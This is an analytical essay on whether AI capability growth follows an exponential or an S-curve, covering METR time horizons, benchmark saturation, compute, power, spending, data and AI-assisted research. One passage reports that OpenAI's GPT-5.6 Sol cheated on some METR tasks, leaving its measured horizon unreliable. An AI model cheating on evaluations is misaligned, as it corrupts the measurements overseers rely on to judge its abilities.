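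Counting failed forecasts makes the bias worse. If a trend keeps growing for twenty years, a pessimistic agency can be wrong twenty times, once in each annual report. A chart of those forecasts looks like overwhelming evidence, but it shows one trend and, often, one agency repeating one assumption. When a trend stops, optimistic forecasts may fail only for as long as people keep publishing them. The chip industry did so for several years after 2004, but most people stop extrapolating a trend once it has visibly slowed. Correct predictions of a plateau are also less likely to become famous, because a flat line makes a less striking chart.

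Of the samples here, Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies come closest to a fair one, because they took whatever cost data they could find before discarding the thirteen. But 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer hardware. They also didn't compare S-curves with their straight lines. Their results support extending a trend by a few years with realistic error bars, but give weaker support beyond a decade. Their data provide little evidence on whether trends as fast as those in AI break more often than slower ones, such as the price of polyethylene.

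## Curves fitted to measurements of AI capability

Test scores are the easiest evidence of AI progress to find, but they are the least suitable for curve-fitting because they cannot exceed a fixed maximum. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Scores on the adapted setup cannot rise any further, so a curve fitted to them will flatten even if models keep improving.

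Exponential growth in capability is enough to produce an S-curve in the share of tasks solved. If the time horizon of new models doubles every seven months, and a model with a horizon of $h$ minutes solves a share $h/(h+60)$ of the tasks that take a person an hour, that share rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off as it approaches 1.

| Month | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
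|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 14 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 28 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 42 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 56 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 70 | 64 hours | 98% |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next, while the score follows an exact logistic curve. The curve's inflection point comes in month 28, when the horizon equals the length of the tasks. With four-hour tasks it would come 14 months later, so the date depends on the test's difficulty and does not indicate a slowdown.

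Scores are hard to interpret even in the middle of the range. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, since "one small step in score could mean a giant leap for capability", or the reverse. A claim about growth rates needs a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

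### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is such a scale, since its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested models on 170 tasks. Sixty-six were small pieces of software work, and the rest ranged from problems in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning to open-ended research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as each task's length.

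For each model, METR then fits the curve

$$p(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + (\ell/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $\ell$ and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $\ell = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. (The example above used $\beta = 1$.) GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on this suite. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

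The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points to fall on a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation, with a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 onwards. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

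### One scale from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues took a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which stitches existing tests together. They assume that the score of model $m$ on test $b$ follows

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores rise with capability on that test. Fitting all the scores at once puts models and tests on one scale. When models saturate an easy test, harder ones take over, and models that have sat both kinds link them. Each test still has a top score, but the combined scale doesn't.

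The price is a unit with no everyday meaning. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out, METR ties its scale to human time, while the combined index has no such anchor. The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that one model is twice as capable as another. Only differences count, and a forecaster looks for a bend in points gained per year on an ordinary plot. Epoch AI publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped it in November 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

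### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon can in principle grow without limit, but any set of tasks used to measure it has a longest task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of those 31 had human timings and that the lengths of the rest are estimates.

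That delayed the problem by a few months. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solves nearly every task, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

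In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The tasks in the 228-task suite are too short to measure the best models. In November, METR replaced it with a suite that contains much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new suite, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The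 new suite can measure longer horizons, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's own data support a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to time horizon against release date for 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

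Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid, and reported an inflection point far in the future. The two teams used overlapping data but disagreed about whether the inflection point had passed, as one would expect when the data barely constrain the curve's ceiling.

The gap between 27 and 340 is weak evidence despite its size, because the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Both scores also come from the data used to fit the curves, with no later models held back as a test.

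Whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms matters more. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes. METR chose its line to minimise errors in logarithms, and the line did worse when the two were compared on errors in minutes. For example, a logistic curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2025, fitted to METR's estimates in minutes, has a ceiling of about 215 minutes. It gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 15 seconds, while METR's estimate was 5.4 minutes. That error is more than twentyfold but adds only 27 to the sum of squared errors, whereas an error of just 10% on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, would add 299.

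The latest few models therefore determine which curve fits better. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 models is a total squared error of about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would produce. METR's interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

The list of models that Ge and colleagues used also omits Claude Opus 4.5. It stops at GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out the same month. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, well above the fitted ceiling, though the interval was very wide (110 to 1,268 minutes).

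Their second model multiplies a base part by a reasoning part. The base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning part has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. This version had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both parts grow exponentially, but this comparison is also in minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this themselves. They call the comparison with METR's curve unfair because the methods minimise different errors, and they list the lack of held-out data as a key limitation. Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The work later became a position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* still claims that the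 inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

METR argues against a logistic trend in time horizons partly because early data leave the curve's ceiling almost undetermined, which is a sound reason. It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit such data just as well as an exponential.

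### What the next models did

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the date on the preprint. The table compares the leading models measured since then with two exponential forecasts, both starting from METR's estimate of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) for Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite. One forecast uses the long-run doubling time of seven months, and the other uses the 89-day doubling time that METR had estimated for models since 2024.

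| Model, and when METR reported it | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 10 hours | 19 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 19 hours | 90 hours |

(METR also added GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. Both sides are making claims about the leading models, so the table leaves these out.)

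The simple sigmoid had a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Later estimates were higher partly because METR enlarged its suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives only five and a half hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than double this adjusted ceiling, though the bottom of its interval was close to it. The estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were clearly above it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the fit first among slowdowns that people declared too early.

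Ge and colleagues expected the two-part model's projections to stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, but they proved too low before then. Continuing METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives about 6 hours for June 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. The model's eventual ceiling was probably too low as well. The reasoning part would have been at half its ceiling in June 2026, so if the base part had nearly levelled off by then, the total could only roughly double, to about 12 hours.

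METR's original exponential was also too low, by a factor of about two. The faster exponential did well until May and was then too high by about the same factor, if a working week on the new suite is comparable with hours on the old one. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already more than the long-run trend implied, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, that forecast seemed "much too conservative".

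These results rule out two particular sigmoids, but not sigmoids with higher ceilings, including any whose inflection point is at a horizon of a few months.

### Fits that bend upwards

METR's estimates of the doubling time get shorter as the starting date gets later.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
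| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report raised the possibility of faster growth since 2024, but had only six data points to support it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and judged progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Later models and the enlarged suite made the case for a faster trend since 2024 much stronger.

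An upward bend can be a single change of pace or the start of ever faster growth. Ever faster growth would eventually follow something like a hyperbola, which Kwa and colleagues found to fit much worse than an exponential in the data up to March 2025. The newest doubling time, 3.6 months or about 110 days, doesn't suggest continued acceleration either. It is no shorter than the estimates for models since 2024, and a curve that kept accelerating should have brought it well below 89 days. So far the record looks more like exponential growth that sped up once, although the change of suite makes the comparison rough.

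Results on other measures are more mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct results) because a computer can check the answers. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Recent training may have helped less there because models get no external tools. But the metric also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in trend.

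The strongest claim of recent acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared progress since October 2025 with the period before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's AECI, a combined score, was 1.9 times as fast as before. For capabilities more broadly, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a central estimate of twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

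That finding is hard to reconcile with the time horizons. If progress had doubled in speed, and each index point corresponded to a fixed number of doublings in time horizon, the doubling time should have fallen from around 100 days before October 2025 to about 50. METR's November figure for leading models is about 110 days. The index and the time horizons may measure different things, or one company may have sped up more than the field, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

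### Whether the scale itself is straight

Calling the growth of time horizons exponential treats every doubling of task length as equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tests this on METR's 228 tasks by estimating how difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. The estimated relation is close to linear except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

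The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, so part of the speed-up in that period may come from the tasks rather than the models. By the same argument, the continued rapid growth above 30 minutes is more impressive than it looks on a plot of horizons. The paper does not dispute the exponential trend.

Human timings are another weak point. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number moves the line up or down on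 a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had given its longest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

There is more reason to doubt that the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability, estimated from Epoch AI's index and METR's chart, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports internal horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

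A constant gap of that size wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. If that continued, curves fitted to the two kinds of work would give very different forecasts. But four months is a short period, and the benchmark figures were converted from another scale rather than measured directly. Employees may also have given better models trickier work.

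Epoch AI's own trial also found that models perform below the level real work requires. It gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its staff's work, and Hong reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's new suite includes some work of this kind. In one task the models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use, and none of the designs was good enough. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, so performance on such work is rising too, though there are still too few tasks to fit a curve to it.

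### What a few more models can settle

New data can distinguish two curves sooner when the curves are further apart and each measurement is more precise. METR's interval for a single recent model typically extends by a factor of two or more in each direction. At the inflection point of a logistic curve, the exponential extrapolated from its early growth is exactly twice the curve's value. A single measurement as precise as METR's could therefore reveal the slowdown only around the inflection point or later.

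Comparisons between models are more precise than those intervals suggest, because all the models face the same tasks and many of the errors cancel. This makes it easier to distinguish growth rates. After a year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be about three times as long as one that doubles every seven months, so measuring one or two leading models at that point can distinguish the two rates.

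New records also rule out low ceilings, as Opus 4.6 and its successors did, but they provide very little evidence about high ones. Suppose that the horizon is now 40 hours and would double every 3.6 months if there were no ceiling. With a logistic ceiling of 100 hours, growth would already be 40% slower and the doubling time would be six months. This slowdown would be visible within a year. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about half a working year, growth would be only 4% slower and the doubling time about five days longer. That difference is much smaller than the 34 days by which METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 changed when it went from 170 tasks to 228.

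## Forecasts built from the inputs to AI progress

Forecasters can't locate a distant ceiling from measurements of AI capability, so they have to look for signs of it elsewhere. For clock frequency, the signs were in power and supply voltage. For AI, forecasters can look at what developers use to improve models and see whether any of those inputs can't keep growing as it has. The main inputs are chips, electricity, money, data and better algorithms.

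### Why steady progress needs exponential inputs

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a small power of the compute $C$, provided that developers divide it well between a bigger model and more text:

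$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, an 11% cut. Each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute, so a developer has to multiply compute by the same factor every year to lower the loss by the same percentage every year.

Suppose a developer instead adds a fixed amount of compute each year, and the first year's addition increases the total tenfold. The loss falls by 11% that year, but the next 11% drop takes ten years and the one after that takes a hundred. Progress can slow sharply when inputs stop growing exponentially, even if nobody cuts spending.

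A new method that reaches the same loss with half the operations has the same effect as doubling training compute, so forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year, or nearly five doublings. On METR's long-run trend, the time horizon doubled 1.7 times a year, so each doubling of the time horizon took nearly three doublings of effective compute.

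That ratio has been observed, but no theory explains it. The scaling law predicts only loss, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

### Chips and electricity

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

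The growth rate therefore halved on a logarithmic scale. Quarterly sales have since grown more than sixfold, so the drop looks more like the end of a one-off surge than the slowdown of a logistic curve. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would have placed the inflection point in 2024 and expected at most one more doubling. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

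Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of the chips in use grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The 4.6 in Li's title is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which rose faster because newer chips improved more at that work than in raw speed.

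A little over half of the growth in chip capacity sold comes from higher spending. Performance per dollar has recently improved 49% a year, so increasing capacity 2.5-fold in a year takes about 1.7 times as much spending. If spending stopped growing, the capacity sold would grow only 49% a year, and its doubling time would rise from nine months to about 21.

Developers would notice that change gradually, because they keep using the chips they already have. If nobody retired any chips, total capacity would still grow about 2.1-fold in the first year after spending levelled off and 1.8-fold in the second. A forecaster tracking spending would therefore detect a sudden levelling-off sooner than one tracking available compute.

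Electricity use grows more slowly than computing capacity, because AI chips do 30% to 40% more work per joule each year. Growth in capacity of 2.5-fold a year therefore implies growth in power of 1.8- to 1.9-fold. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the group's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power. The difference implies an efficiency gain of 43% a year at the largest sites.

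In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. That share of the power would be about 7 gigawatts, while the country's power stations supply around 500 on average. If their power use grew 1.8-fold a year, AI chips in the United States would use a tenth of that supply by about spring 2029 and all of it four years later.

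The country can build more power stations, so a tenth is not a hard limit. But electricity supply has never grown by anything like 80% a year, and once AI is a large part of demand, its electricity use can't grow much faster than supply. While AI's share is still small, its use can grow much faster, just as solar power can still grow 30% a year in a market that grows 3%.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026, or 1.8 times as much. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $6 trillion. At the same pace, the four companies would reach it in

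$$\frac{\ln(6000/740)}{\ln 1.8} \approx 3.6$$

years, or 3.9 if world output grows 5% a year in dollars.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 3.1% |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 5.3% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to factories, so by 2030 four companies would account for about a fifth of all investment. Anyone who thinks 5% is too strict can allow 10%, but that buys only 15 more months. (Some of the money also goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.)

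Financing may become difficult well before that. Epoch AI's data centre research found in June that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and investors have to believe that AI will earn the money back. Demand isn't the obstacle for now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

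AI developers' own spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At its current pace, Anthropic's spending alone would reach 5% of world output in about three and a half years.

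Neither company can keep growing that fast while world chip capacity grows 2.5-fold. Both have outpaced the total partly by taking a larger share of it, and a share can't exceed 100%. This source of growth will run out, like the gains from the deeper pipelines of the 1990s.

### Data and algorithms

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be training on all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. In the usual training recipe, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so five times the compute requires about 2.2 times the text.

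Companies rarely publish how much text they train on. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models have 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. If text use grew 2.2-fold a year from there, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three years.

Developers have been getting more out of data by improving it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Reinforcement learning needs less human text because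 it can use problems whose answers a computer checks. The stock of text therefore limits one way of training models, much as 5-volt nMOS circuits had a limit that CMOS removed.

Those factors multiply to 44 over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. The experiment covered only pretraining and used at most $10^{19}$ operations, and some methods help more as models get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If much of the measured progress comes from such methods, it depends on compute continuing to grow. Davidson expects the effect to be small in companies' own figures, because the companies probably compare methods every few months, and compute changes little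 in that time.

At Anthropic, algorithms seem to matter more than the size of training runs. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about five times that many. A forecaster who assumed that better models need ever larger training runs would have underestimated Anthropic's models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

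Algorithmic efficiency has no known limit, but the human brain offers a rough comparison. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations per second are probably enough to match what a brain does. At that rate, a person who becomes an expert in thirty years, or about a billion seconds, uses about $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of $10^{26}$. Sixfold efficiency gains each year would close that gap in two and a half years. Efficiency could improve beyond that point, since a better learner than the brain may be possible. The brain may also be an unfair target because evolution did part of the work in advance.

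### What slower compute growth would do

The effect of a slowdown in compute depends on whether algorithms keep improving despite the slowdown. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. The table starts from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and, for simplicity, treats the entire non-algorithmic share as compute.

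| Growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms are unaffected | Doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5-fold a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Falls to 49% a year | 4.1 to 4.7 months | 8.3 months |
| Stops | 4.5 to 6 months | growth dies out |

In the middle row, spending levels off while chips keep getting cheaper. Capability would still grow exponentially, but at between less than half and nearly nine tenths of its present rate. The slowdown would be similar to the one in processor performance after 2004, but smaller.

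The right-hand column follows if good ideas get harder to find and researchers need more and more experiments to find them. Human researchers can't test many more ideas without more chips, so the truth is probably closer to that column than the companies' recent progress suggests. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected AI progress to slow as training compute and research staff grew more slowly, before accounting for any help from AI itself.

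### AI that speeds up AI research

If better models find better algorithms faster, AI progress supplies one of its own inputs. In November 2026 this possibility led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. The group forecasts when AI will become a superhuman researcher, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

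The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$), so they take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

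Several methods then gave similar dates. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027.

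The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods extend a steep recent trend at one company, and the underlying estimate is imprecise. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, which becomes 1.2 to 2.4 times for AI's part. The rate of change is even less certain. In one version, the group assumes that AI sped up progress by 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had forecast coding speed-ups by assuming that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Under that assumption, the excess in those two figures rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If the May figure had been 1.4, the doubling time would be more than seven months.

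Karthik Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

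Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. This split affects how long the acceleration can last, because money and electricity limit how much compute can be bought.

The same formula explains why large gains in programming have sped up overall progress only slightly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Even if engineering were the only labour involved, software progress would be $1.6^{0.55}$, or 1.3, times as fast. If software is 70% of AI progress, overall progress would then be 1.2 times as fast.

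Google DeepMind's experience fits that account. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more compute and organisational investment.

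According to The News International, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might have kept the index rising at its old rate. The October report is still the better evidence because it gives measurements, while Kavukcuoglu made only a general attribution.

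Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil had argued that research depends on experiments and data as well as thinking, so even a large number of AI researchers would soon be limited by compute. Erdil also thought that AI still lacked many abilities that most jobs require.

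Much of the disagreement is about how well labour can replace compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a thousand times the labour makes software progress 45 times as fast on the same chips. If experiments are a true bottleneck, the gain levels off long before that. Data from the past few years can't settle the question, because labour and compute both grew. The best test would be a company that gained a lot of AI labour while its research compute stayed flat, but no leading company has been in that position.

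### How recent forecasts have scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress.

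| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
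| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | 2026 |

Leaders of AI companies were mostly the ones who expected too much, and only by a little. Todd estimates that someone who allowed six to 18 months for what they predicted within six would have done well. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, though its revenue forecast was too low. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

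Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between it and the earlier trend. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, early on an S-curve of test scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

This record counts against people who assumed that progress was about to slow, but it covers only one period, in which the trend held or steepened, and the measures in the table moved together. A similar exercise in 2003 would have correctly found that people who extended the trend in clock frequency had forecast better than the sceptics for thirty years, but it would not have helped anyone predict that the trend would end around 2005.

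### A limit without a formula

The limit on Dennard scaling followed from the formula for leakage, which engineers already knew. They misjudged when scaling would reach it, but they didn't have to guess whether a limit existed or which quantity it applied to.

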